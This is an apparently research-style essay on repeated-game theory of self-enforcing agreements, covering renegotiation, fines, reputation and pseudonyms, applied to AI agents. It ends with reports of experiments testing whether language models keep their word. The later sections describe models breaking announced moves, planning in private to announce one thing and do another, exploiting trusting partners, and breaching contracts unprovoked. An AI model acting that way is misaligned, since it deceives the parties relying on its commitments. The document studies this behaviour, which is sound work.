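Suppose interest is 10%, the outside penalty for default is 110, and the good project returns 22 percentage points more than the bad one. In the last period, the borrower will repay a loan of up to 100, because the 110 due with interest is no more than the penalty. One period earlier, a default would also cost the borrower 22 in lost returns on the next loan, so it will repay up to 120. One period before that, the limit is 144. But if the bad project can absorb only 130, insisting on it after a default would shrink that loan and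 cost the lender interest, so both sides would agree to drop the threat. In the period before that one, the lender therefore has no believable threat, and the limit is 100 again. Over a long relationship, credit shrinks for a few periods, jumps back up and shrinks again, though nothing outside the relationship has changed.

### Buying off a punishment

So far, the mill and the bakery have had no way to pay each other outside the trade itself. Agents with payment accounts can, so they may renegotiate the one-week penance. In the punishment week the mill gets 0 and the bakery gets 3, while cooperating would produce a total of 4. The mill's agent can offer the bakery a payment, t, to skip the punishment and cooperate immediately. Before the payment, the bakery loses 1 by skipping and the mill gains 2, so any t between 1 and 2 leaves both better off.

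Whether the deal holds now depends on how well the bakery's agent bargains. Cheating gains the mill 1, and the mill pays t a week later, so the payment deters cheating only if δt ≥ 1. With δ at 0.8, t must be at least 1.25. If the mill's agent can negotiate the payment down to 1.10, cheating and then settling is profitable. If the two agents always split the gain equally, t is 1.5, and the threshold for δ rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the talks fail and the mill expects another chance to settle the following week, it also needs δ to be at least 2/3 to go through with the punishment week.

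It would be safer to make the payment part of the plan from the start, as a fine. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) find that two-player games of this sort always have an equilibrium that passes the strong test if the players are patient enough and have enough money each period, meaning more than three times the most that anyone can win or lose in a single round. As δ approaches 1, every such equilibrium becomes close to efficient. The theory doesn't determine how the players split the gains, since any efficient split that gives each side more than it could secure alone can pass the test.

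For the supplier whose costs jump, a fine can replace ending the relationship as the punishment for refusing to deliver. With δ at 0.7 and a price of 10.91 in expensive periods, if the relationship ended after a refusal, the supplier would lose about 7.3 and the buyer 32.7, or 40 in total. Suppose instead that the supplier owes a fine of 7.3 at the start of the next period, and there is no trade until it pays. The supplier nets zero whether it pays or stays away, so the fine deters it just as much as ending the relationship would. But the buyer now stands to get the whole 40, so it has no wish to waive the fine. Levin's bonus contracts also let the parties punish a breach by changing how they split the gain while they keep trading, because the split doesn't affect whether such a deal holds.

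A fine still needs a wasteful punishment behind it in case the offender refuses to pay. In the supplier case, both sides lose a period of trade after a refusal. Baliga and Evans explain why the parties can't avoid this by trading as normal and adding a larger fine after each refusal. In the mill's game, a party that ignored every fine and kept cheating a cooperative partner would collect 3 a week. Each side would therefore pay its fines only if that left it with at least 3, but cooperation produces only 4 for the two of them.

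They also consider the objection that an offender might refuse a heavy fine because it feels unfair, even if refusing leaves it worse off. They reply that the offender accepted the terms freely and then broke them, so the fine isn't clearly unfair. Mostly, though, they assume that players maximize their expected payoffs.

### Rival views of what talk can undo

Economists have never agreed on a single definition of renegotiation-proofness, partly because agreements that undermine themselves can pass the weak test. Ray gives a game with two modest equilibria, one paying the players 1 and 2 and the other paying them 2 and 1. A third outcome pays them 8 each. The pair of modest outcomes passes the weak test. Yet the players could sustain 8 each today even if they expected only those two outcomes from tomorrow on. Both would prefer a plan that starts with 8 each, so they would want to replace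 a modest outcome whenever it came due.

David Pearce, whose 1987 proposal Farrell and Maskin summarize, compares plans with each other rather than comparing outcomes within a plan. A punishment may hurt both sides, as long as it isn't worse for both than the worst outcome in some other self-enforcing plan. He reasons that parties who want to cooperate need some threat, and have no good reason to object to an unpleasant one if every alternative involves something at least as bad. On this view, patient players lose almost nothing from being able to renegotiate. The grim trigger still fails Pearce's test in the mill's game when δ is 0.8, because a week of penance also sustains cooperation and both parties prefer even that week, at 1.6 and 2.2, to permanent defection, at 1 and 1.

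Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim, whom Farrell and Maskin also discuss, question whether an agreement to forgive would hold. Both assume that the original plan remains in force as a social norm and that either party can return to it at any time. Asheim noticed that this can make forgiveness risky. Suppose the mill and the bakery plan to defect for two weeks after a breach and then resume cooperation. In the second week, the mill's agent proposes resuming early. The bakery's agent agrees but defects anyway, getting 3 that week instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. Defecting that week was part of the original plan, so the bakery hasn't breached it, and cooperation resumes the next week on schedule. The mill gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by sitting out the punishment, so an agent that foresees this won't make the offer. The bakery would also gain by doing this in the first week,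 because both sides know that the second week of punishment will go ahead regardless.

Punishments that hurt both sides can therefore survive if neither party trusts the other's offer to forgive. AI agents may well have reason for such distrust, since Shi and colleagues found that language models often departed from moves they had announced. But this argument doesn't show that the grim trigger survives renegotiation. If the bakery accepted the mill's offer of a fresh start and then cheated, it would gain 1 once and lose 1 in every later week. With δ above 1/2, the bakery would rather keep its word, so the mill can safely make the offer.

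Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, object that the usual definitions leave out the bargaining. In their model, the parties negotiate at the start of every period and can pay each other. If they agree, they play the best continuation available. If they don't, they play a fallback for that period, which may be bad for both, and negotiate again in the next. The fallback is seldom used, but it determines what each side can demand. Miller and Watson find that good play under agreement generally requires poor play under disagreement. They think this is realistic, and in an earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, they cite strikes and lockouts as cases in which negotiating parties deliberately destroy value.

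Bargaining power matters much more here than in Levin's theory. The draft includes a game in which a worker can make a costly effort that benefits an employer. If the employer takes the whole gain from every negotiation, the worker has nothing to lose by slacking, so it won't make the effort, however patient the two sides are. Otherwise, the worker can lose its share of the gain. When trade added $1,000 a week and δ was 0.8, Levin's limit on the mill's reward for careful milling was $4,000. If the mill's careful work creates that whole gain and the mill gets half of anything the two sides negotiate, the limit in Miller and Watson's model is $2,000.

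Their theory can also rule out cooperation that Farrell and Maskin would accept. With equal bargaining power, patient players can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma only if their total payoff is higher when one side defects and the other cooperates than when both defect. The mill's game meets this condition, with totals of 3 and 2. If the lone cooperator got −1 instead of 0, the two totals would be equal and the theory would rule out cooperation at any δ. The one-week penance, which uses one-sided defection as the punishment, would still pass the weak test for patient players.

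A plan could also punish a party for proposing forgiveness. In the draft's bargaining, one party, chosen at random, makes a statement and the other answers yes or no. Neither message is binding. Standard game theory lets players attach any meaning to such messages, so a plan could treat "let's forget it" as a second breach. It could also ignore all talk, in which case even the grim trigger would survive renegotiation. Miller and Watson exclude such plans by assumption. Two of their axioms let the parties discuss changes to the plan in a meaningful way. The third requires that what happens after failed talks not depend on how they failed, so a party can't be worse off merely for having made the offer.

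In *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (2023), Miller and Watson argue that without assumptions like these, details such as who makes the final offer have no effect on which payoffs are possible, so the choice among those payoffs is arbitrary. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that their axioms are right. The axioms describe how the parties interpret one another, which depends on who the parties are.

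### Agents that can talk at any time

The assumption that both sides can reopen a plan after every move fits AI agents better than two firms whose lawyers meet once a year. Farrell and Maskin also assume that the parties negotiate competently and fully know each other's payoffs. That assumption fits less well, because the bakery's agent often can't tell whether a late shipment was a breach or an accident.

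If the agents can also make payments, a punishment must hold up when the offender offers money as well as when it apologizes. Miller and Watson's model and Baliga and Evans's work on fines are then better guides than the original tests. An agent that settles for too little weakens its principal's deterrent, even though each settlement looks like a gain at the time.

DeMarzo and Asheim's assumption that the old plan outlives any new agreement may fit when the plan is stored somewhere the agents can't change it. The bakery might tell its agent to apply a fixed penalty after every bad shipment and give it no authority to waive the penalty. Nothing the mill's agent said could then get the penalty waived. But the mill has to know about the instruction and believe that the bakery won't change it, and the bakery's managers have the same reason to relent that their agent would have had. Telling an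 agent to treat every request for forgiveness as a new breach has the same weakness. It would also penalize a mill that asked for relief after a bad harvest.

A penance or a fine that pays the victim can work even if the agents talk constantly and nothing prevents them from renegotiating, provided that the victim's agent understands that forgiving would leave it worse off. The agent must also actually collect what it is owed, and experiments are needed to test whether language models do so.

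All of these results are for two parties. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions are right for three or more, because some of the parties could strike a new bargain without the others. If three bakeries agree to boycott a mill that cheated one of them, the mill can try to win back just one of them by offering it cheap flour.

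## Theory: what a reputation can and cannot enforce

Economists have two explanations for why a mill that cheats one bakery may lose the business of other bakeries. The other bakeries may be unsure what type of trader the mill is, and learn from the cheating that they can't trust it. Or they may know that any mill cheats when cheating is profitable, and refuse to deal with this one to punish it on the victim's behalf.

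### Acting like someone who never gives in

A party with many partners may carry out a punishment it would rather drop, because the others are watching. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied this with a chain store that can start price wars against new competitors. Their payoffs also fit a bakery that buys once from each of twenty mills in turn, where each mill can see the earlier deals. If a mill delivers good flour, it gets 0 and the bakery gets 2. If it delivers bad flour, it gains 1/2 if the bakery accepts the flour and loses 1/2 if the bakery rejects it. The bakery gets 0 for accepting bad flour and −1 for rejecting it, because its ovens then stand idle.

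If the mills know all this, the bakery never rejects anything. It has no mills left to deter after the twentieth, so by backward induction all twenty cheat.

Now suppose the mills think there is a one-in-ten chance that the bakery is a stickler that prefers rejecting bad flour to using it. An ordinary bakery then has a reason to act like a stickler. Once it accepts a bad load, everyone knows it is ordinary, and every later mill cheats. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a mill delivers honestly if it thinks the chance of a stickler is above (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of mills left, including itself. A 10% chance is enough as long as at least four mills remain, so the first seventeen are honest and the bakery doesn't have to reject any of their flour.

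The eighteenth mill cheats. An ordinary bakery rejects the mill's load with probability 1/3, so the total chance of a rejection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. After seeing a rejection, the nineteenth mill puts the chance that the bakery is a stickler at 0.1/0.4, or 25%, which leaves the mill indifferent between honesty and cheating.

A very small doubt is enough. If the chance of a stickler is one in a thousand, only the last nine mills are tempted, whether there are twenty or two hundred. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explored the same idea in a companion article that modeled firms more realistically. In another 1982 article, the four economists showed that such doubts can also restore cooperation in the early rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a known end.

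This gives the bakery a reason, missing from the two-party theory, to refuse when a mill offers money for forgiveness. The offer has to cover what the bakery would lose when later mills expected the same treatment. An agent that can settle in secret has no such reason, because later partners would not find out.

Reputation can also make disputes worse. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, each side is unsure how tough the other is. Both may keep fighting to protect their reputations, even when each is almost certain to lose money in the short run.

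### What patience buys

A mill can build a reputation for honesty in the same way. The working paper *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) uses a game with these payoffs, applied here to a mill that sells to a different bakery each week. The mill's payoff comes first.

| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| **Proper flour** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
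| **Cheap flour** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A bakery places a large order if it thinks the chance of proper flour is above 50%. Suppose the bakeries initially see a 1% chance that the mill is committed to always shipping proper flour, and they can check the flour after each delivery. An ordinary mill imitates the committed type. Any bakery that places a small order must think the chance of proper flour is at most 50%, so when proper flour arrives, the estimated chance that the mill is committed at least doubles. Six doublings take that estimate from 1% to above 50%, after which every bakery orders large, so the mill receives at most six small orders.

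In the worst case the mill gets 0 for six weeks and 2 a week from then on, for a discounted average of 2δ⁶. That is 1.88 when δ is 0.99, but only 0.52 when δ is 0.8, which is less than the 1 it could get by shipping cheap flour forever.

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proves the general result that a patient enough player earns almost as much as if it could commit to its best strategy, as long as others see any chance that it is committed to that strategy. The lecture notes *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) set out the proof, which limits the number of periods in which others doubt the player in the same way. Because the result holds in every equilibrium, it rules out the bad one in which everyone expects cheating and cheating occurs.

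But the mill has to survive the weeks when its reputation is still in doubt. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that the result can fail when a player's relationships may end before it has convinced anyone. For example, a new mill that goes bankrupt after three small orders never gets the benefit of the seventh order.

### Why such a reputation fades

The bakeries in this example could always tell what they had received, but buyers often can't. The main theorem about such cases, which Cripps and colleagues published in 2004, is that a party can't permanently keep a reputation for behavior against its interests when others see its conduct only through noisy signals.

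Suppose a baking test passes 90% of proper loads and 60% of cheap ones. If the bakeries were certain that even an ordinary mill would ship proper flour this week, they would blame a failed test on bad luck and keep the same opinion of the mill. An ordinary mill would then have no reason to ship proper flour, so it must cheat at least some of the time, and the bakeries gradually learn its type from the test results.

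A mill with an excellent reputation can cheat once without losing much of it. If the bakeries are 99% sure that the mill is the committed type and expect any other type to ship cheap flour, one failed test lowers their confidence only to about 96%. But after twenty cheap loads, a typical result is eight failures and twelve passes, which lowers their confidence to about 16%.

This doesn't contradict Levine and Fudenberg, whose result is about a patient player's average payoff from the start. The player may earn most of that payoff before the reputation fades. Cripps and colleagues also note that a reputation can last forever if others observe conduct perfectly, because a single breach then reveals that the player isn't committed to good conduct. An agent's reputation for paying on time should therefore last longer than its reputation for quality, which others can only estimate.

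They conclude that lasting reputations need a continuing source of doubt, such as the possibility that a party's type changes. A firm may get new managers, for example, so its customers have to keep checking on it and it has to keep proving itself.

### Strangers who punish for the victim

A community can punish cheats even when nobody is uncertain about anyone's type. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that traders who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even if each knows only what has happened to it. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, describe how this works. Each trader cooperates until someone cheats it, then cheats everyone it meets. Cheating spreads through the community this way, so a patient trader won't start it.

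Contagious punishment applies the grim trigger to a whole community, so innocent traders suffer along with the cheat. Each victim must also be willing to cheat others in turn, even though it could slow the spread by cooperating. Ghosh and Ray think the method has poor prospects in large anonymous populations. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that large groups containing a few bad actors can't sustain cooperation without communication.

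Kandori's other main result, which is more promising, is that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if each trader carries a label, such as a reputation or a license, and the community updates the labels by a consistent rule, though choosing that rule is hard. This is indirect reciprocity, in which traders treat a partner according to how that partner treated others.

Suppose mill B ships low-quality flour to bakery C. Bakery A hears about it and holds back part of its own payment to B. Later, trader D looks up A's record to judge A's conduct. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify the possible rules for this judgment by how much information they use.

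| Type of record | What D can see | What D may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | A defected | A is a cheat |
| Second-order | A defected on B, which had a bad reputation | A was justified |
| Third-order | The same, and that A's own reputation was good | A was entitled to punish B |

The simplest first-order rule, image scoring, approves of all cooperation and disapproves of all defection, so it marks A as a cheat for punishing B. If A values its reputation, it will pay B in full, and B will go unpunished. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) explain in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* that under image scoring a partner's record has no effect on one's own future. Traders will therefore reward good partners and punish bad ones only if they are indifferent between the two.

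Rules based on standing fix this by letting traders defect on partners in bad standing without losing their own good standing. But to judge A, D must know whether B was in bad standing. That depends on whether C deserved what B did to it, and so on back through earlier deals. A digital record could store much more of this history than gossip can, but someone would still have to decide whether B's flour was substandard.

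Clark and colleagues propose a simpler system. Each trader's record counts only that trader's own defections, whatever the reason for them. A record is good while the count is below a limit, and two traders cooperate only if both have good records. If A defects to punish B, the defection counts against A, but one defection isn't enough to make A's record bad.

This works only for some payoffs. Rescale the game so that mutual cooperation gives each side 1 and mutual defection gives 0. Let g be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and l the loss avoided by defecting on a defector. Clark and colleagues' system needs

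g < l/(1+l).

In the mill's original game, g and l are both 1, so the condition fails. No other system that records only a trader's own actions can robustly support cooperation there either. If g is 0.5 and l is 2.5, the condition holds, and about 71% of traders can cooperate when they trade for a long time and errors are rare. The value of l matters because, as with the week of penance, the punisher must want to punish. Even a trader one mark away from losing its good record must prefer to defect on a known cheat, and it will only if cooperating with the cheat would bring a large loss.

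Wei and colleagues extend indirect reciprocity to groups. Under the most successful rules in their three-player game, a trader in good standing cooperates only when both partners have good reputations. But under some of these rules, too many bad reputations at once can lead to lasting defection across the whole population. The language models they assessed became more punitive when given richer information, but didn't fully follow this pattern.

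### When a new name costs nothing

All of this assumes that a cheater keeps its name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model what happens when anyone can take a new name for free. Players meet at random, see each other's full histories and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each period, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

If names were permanent, players could cooperate with newcomers and punish only known cheats. This fails when players can take new names at will, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone defects, but then one mistake or one malicious player would destroy cooperation for everyone.

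The workable way to deter players from cheating and then changing their names is to treat newcomers worse. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player often defects. An established player that cheats and changes its name is treated as a newcomer again. If 10% of players leave each period, established players need to defect on newcomers about 58% of the time to deter cheating.

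Genuine newcomers are treated worse because they might be cheats returning under new names. The dues reduce the average payoff by a fraction α/(2−α), which is about 5% when α is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better. An established player must always be better off than a newcomer, or it would cheat and start again. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. Similarly, new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers trading cards for the game *Magic* had to send theirs first.

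An entry fee serves the same purpose more openly, but a fee high enough to deter rich traders can keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that certifies one permanent pseudonym per person in each marketplace. Encryption can prevent the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Using a certified pseudonym is optional, but a trader that refuses shows that it wants to be able to abandon its identity.

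In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) apply the problem to AI agents. In their model, a good record brings in business but also increases the amount an agent could steal. Suppose an agent's record earns its owner $500 a month, and a new account would need six months to reach the same level. Abandoning the old account costs $3,000 in lost earnings. If customers have prepaid $10,000, the owner gains by taking the money and starting again. A deposit of more than $7,000, forfeited on misconduct, would remove the temptation. But deposits also make honest business more expensive, and Gatta and colleagues find that deposits can change how much effort an honest agent puts into its work.

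A newcomer may also be able to avoid the dues by faking a reputation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that fabricating an agent's reputation in one blockchain registry took a single feedback record, which cost less than six cents.

### Whose record it is

A record deters cheating only if it belongs to whoever would gain from the cheating. An AI agent's record could belong to the account, the model, the particular deployment of that model, or the principal.

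An account is the easiest identity to track, but it is also the easiest to abandon, and its owner can change the model behind it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists model swapping among the threats to agent identity, along with owners who refuse responsibility for their agents' actions. If partners ignore changes of model, a principal can build a good record with one model and then exploit that record with another.

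If the record is attached to a model that many firms run, each firm has little reason to protect the shared reputation. Suppose one of a thousand firms cheats for a gain of $500, and the resulting distrust costs every firm $2. The cheat still comes out $498 ahead, although the distrust costs the firms $2,000 in total. A breach by one firm's agent is some evidence about all the others, so the record may help other agents predict what the model will do. But refusing to deal with the model mostly punishes innocent firms.

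A deployment combines the model with instructions, stored memories and procedures. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) treats the instructions, memories and procedures as the lasting agent and the model as a replaceable part. On that view, the agent's record should survive a model update. But the paper tests whether different models keep to the same declared identity, and doesn't follow one agent through a change of model. Its tests therefore can't establish that an honest agent stays honest after an update.

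That leaves the principal, which chooses the model, writes the instructions and keeps the profits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified principal in a way that other agents can see. A reputation system can then ignore praise that one principal's agents give each other. This resembles Friedman and Resnick's permanent pseudonym, but the certificate has to belong to the principal because an agent can be copied.

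A record held by the principal also carries over when the model is updated. If partners discarded the whole record at each update, an agent about to be replaced would have no reputation to protect. Partners can still be somewhat less sure what to expect after an update. By Cripps and colleagues' reasoning, this new uncertainty could even help keep the principal honest.

### Starting small

If partners have no reliable records, they can start with a small order and increase it once the other side has proved itself. Ghosh and Ray cite lenders in Pakistan who gave new borrowers "testing loans". They also cite Kenyan rose exporters who made smaller cuts to deliveries for longer-standing clients when political violence reduced the exporters' supplies.

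This theory explains why new relationships have to be worse than old ones. Suppose full cooperation earns each partner 1 a week, cheating earns a one-time extra 1, and δ is 0.8. A cheat can immediately find a new partner who knows nothing of its past. If every relationship began with full cooperation, a cheat would lose nothing by moving on, so everyone would cheat.

The best arrangement in their model makes a new relationship worth an average of only 0.75 a week. For example, the partners might trade nothing in the first week, about 69% of the full amount in the second, and the full amount from then on. Someone who cheats an established partner gains 1 but then earns an average of 0.75 a week instead of 1. With δ at 0.8, that loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1, just enough to deter cheating.

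Two newcomers would both rather skip the slow start. If they begin at full volume while everyone else still starts small, they earn 1 a week from the first week. Neither will cheat, because a cheat would have to go through the slow start with someone else. But if every pair does this, a cheat loses nothing by starting again with someone new, and cooperation collapses. The slow start works only if the parties don't negotiate it away, and the same is true of a punishment that both sides would agree to waive.

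Kranton (1996), in *The formation of cooperative relationships*, found that the temptation to skip this stage disappears if new partners are uncertain enough about how much the other values the future. Ghosh and Ray reached a similar conclusion the same year. If some strangers always cheat, a cautious first order is in the pair's own interest because it limits the loss. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, also studied partners who are unsure of each other, and found that starting small is the only equilibrium that meets a strong renegotiation condition.

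In his summary of the 1996 article, Ray says the shortsighted traders make cooperation possible by making it harder to start over. Many of them may be needed. In one example, deals come in a single size, and cheating an honest stranger pays twice as much as cooperating. A patient trader could then do better by cheating one stranger after another than by cooperating, unless fewer than half of those looking for a partner were patient. Agents that meet mostly honest strangers, and know it, would have little reason to start small. A marketplace could instead cap the size of first deals, since two newcomers can't agree between themselves to lift the cap.

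## Experiments: do agents keep agreements that nothing enforces?

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents keep agreements that no court, escrow or public record supports. In theory, a party with nothing to lose breaks its word as soon as it would gain by doing so. Agents may behave differently because their underlying models learned from human writing, which includes many examples of people keeping inconvenient promises. They may also misjudge what benefits them.

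### Promises in games played once

Shi and colleagues tested nine models on six standard games for groups of three to five players. In one of them, the Public Goods game, every player starts with five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool. The pool then grows by half, and the players split it equally. Each player earns the most by keeping all five tokens, even though the group as a whole earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

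The experimenters wrote all the announcements, including the model's own, and tested every relevant combination. The model read the rules, the move it had supposedly announced and a summary of the other players' announcements, then chose its real move in private.

On average, models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The other seven models fell between 54% and 67%. Group size had almost no effect on these rates.

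These rates depend heavily on which announcements the experimenters assigned. In Public Goods, they assigned each of the six possible contributions as the announcement equally often, so a model that always contributes nothing will break its announcement five times in six. Roughly the same is true of the other two games with six possible moves. In the three games with only two moves, a model that always picks the more profitable one will break its announcement half the time. Over all six games, pure profit-seeking would give a rate of about two-thirds. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7%, so it seems to have ignored its announcements altogether.

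Breaking an announcement doesn't always hurt the group. Suppose five people fish a lake that collapses if they take more than 15 fish in total, and their announcements add up to 12. Someone who announced 2 and takes 5 gains 3 fish without harming the lake. On average, models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would harm it. The lower rate suggests some restraint, but in Public Goods, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini took nearly every chance to gain by harming the others.

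Qwen3-30B's low rate isn't clear evidence of honesty either. In about four-fifths of the scenarios in one game, it stuck to its announcement even though another move would have earned it more and harmed nobody. It may have failed to find the better move.

Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasons the models gave for breaking 20,428 announcements. For most models, most of these reasons showed little or no recognition that the model was breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly maximizing payoffs without reflection. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the breach without mentioning it.

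A bigger problem is that the models hadn't made these promises themselves. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break a promise someone else wrote for it would probably break its own too. That isn't obvious, since people often feel less bound by promises others make in their name.

### The same games over ten rounds

*When Agents Lie* let agents make their own announcements. Five agents played one of the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing those of the agents before it, and then chose its move in private. Afterwards, everyone saw what the others had announced, done and earned. Each agent rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5 and saw those ratings again when it planned the next round. The prompts didn't include the number of rounds.

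The table shows how often agents broke their own announcements when all five ran the same model.

| Game | The problem players face | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Splitting the bill equally rewards expensive orders | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
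| Volunteer's Dilemma | Someone must volunteer, but the others earn more | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | Contributions help everyone but cost the giver | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude's agents kept every promise in the Weakest Link, but none of them could have gained by breaking one. Players in this game choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. If the other four choose 5, a player earns 5 by also choosing 5 and only 4 by choosing 4. Claude's agents earned 5 in every round.

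The Diner's Dilemma does reward cheating, because it is a prisoner's dilemma with five players. A cheap dish gives a diner $5 of enjoyment and adds $2 to the shared bill, while an expensive one gives $10 and adds $8. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if all five order the cheap dish, but only $2 ahead if all five order the expensive one. If just one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner comes out $6.80 ahead and the others $1.80 each.

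Llama's agents broke their word in 98.4% of their moves in this game by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They still earned an average of 2.99, almost as much as perfect cooperation would have brought. GPT-5.2's agents broke their word about as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and they earned 2.00. A breach rate measures only how often words and actions differ, so a high rate need not mean that anyone was harmed, since an agent can also break its word by treating others better than it promised.

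Llama's agents behaved more oddly in El Farol Bar. They announced that they would go out and then stayed home, so all five earned nothing in nearly every round, when two of them could have gone and earned $10 each.

Breach rates followed four patterns over the ten rounds. Some stayed high, as GPT-5.2's did in the Diner's Dilemma. Others dropped sharply after the first round. Claude's rate in the same game fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, then mostly stayed between 12% and 28%. In the Weakest Link, Llama's rate fell more slowly, from 72% in the first round to 10% in the last. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to about a third.

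More honesty didn't always bring more cooperation. Claude's agents earned about 2.00 in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, so they were still ordering the expensive dish and had mostly stopped announcing the cheap one. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2's breach rate fell from 97% to 5%, but its agents' earnings also fell, from 5.12 to 5.03, close to the 5 that players earn when nobody contributes. The agents had learned to announce truthfully that they would give almost nothing. Claude's breach rate fell about as far in this game, but its agents' earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, more than two-fifths of the way to the 7.50 they would have earned with full cooperation.

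The private plans help show whether agents intended to break their word. In the Diner's Dilemma, almost every breach by GPT-5.2 and Llama followed a plan to announce one thing and do another. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches did, so its agents usually seem to have changed their minds after hearing the others. However, the plans are only what the agents wrote down, and the prompt may have influenced them. It had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would announce, which could suggest that the two might differ.

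### When models read announcements differently

*When Agents Lie* also tested groups that mixed models. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, Llama earned 0.82 and the others 2.37. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the other agents announced that they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one.

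These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Llama took false announcements at face value, and letting it announce last, after it had heard everyone else, made its losses worse. It earned 0.23 among the GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among the Claude agents.

Claude and GPT-5.2 treated each other's announcements with more suspicion. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, all of them ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00. In the first round, they nearly always announced the cheap dish, but by the fourth they truthfully announced the expensive one. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 as they became more predictable, even though nobody earned any more.

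It is hard to predict which model will lose. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the others. A firm that wants to know how its agent will fare with a particular partner will probably have to test that combination.

An experiment with five diners is also a weak test of a deal between two firms. If one diner cheats and another stops cooperating in response, everyone's bill goes up, whereas a bakery can stop buying from just the mill that cheated it.

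### A catering contract over eleven weeks

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) study a setting closer to the mill and the bakery in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. In their simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over eleven weeks. The customer pays in the odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup in the even ones. The customer makes six payments and the caterer makes five deliveries, so the customer moves first and last.

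Only the customer knows what the dishes are worth to it, and only the caterer sees ingredient prices, how much of each order arrives and how much of its stock spoils. In the most uncertain version, each ingredient's price is equally likely to be high or low, between half and all of an order arrives, and up to two units of each ingredient left over from the last delivery spoil.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but many of the contracts were poor. About 15% left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. Only 77.4% gave a careful caterer at least a 95% chance of delivering everything it had promised. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple bargaining program that gradually lowered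 its demands did better than the agents, even though it also kept its information private.

None of the contracts contained a contingency clause, although Sajja and colleagues calculate that such clauses could have made the contracts more valuable without making them less reliable. When the experimenters suggested adding clauses because the other side might default, the agents added more, but the clauses they chose hardly improved the chance that the caterer could perform.

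To study performance separately, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts of their own and gave each one to a fresh agent, so the agent was carrying out terms it hadn't negotiated. Its partner was a program they call the rational conditional complier, which looks for the most profitable way to act that still has at least a 95% chance of satisfying the whole contract. If the other side breaches, the program stops paying or delivering for good, in effect applying the grim trigger within a single contract.

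The experimenters also put the same program in the agent's place to see what a competent party that tried to keep the contract would have earned. The table compares the program with agents acting as the caterer. A breach is unprovoked if the customer has kept its side of the contract.

| Caterer | Contracts with an unprovoked breach | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.90 |
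| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | $54.70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | $40.70 |
| Conditional complier | 2.8% | $49.00 |

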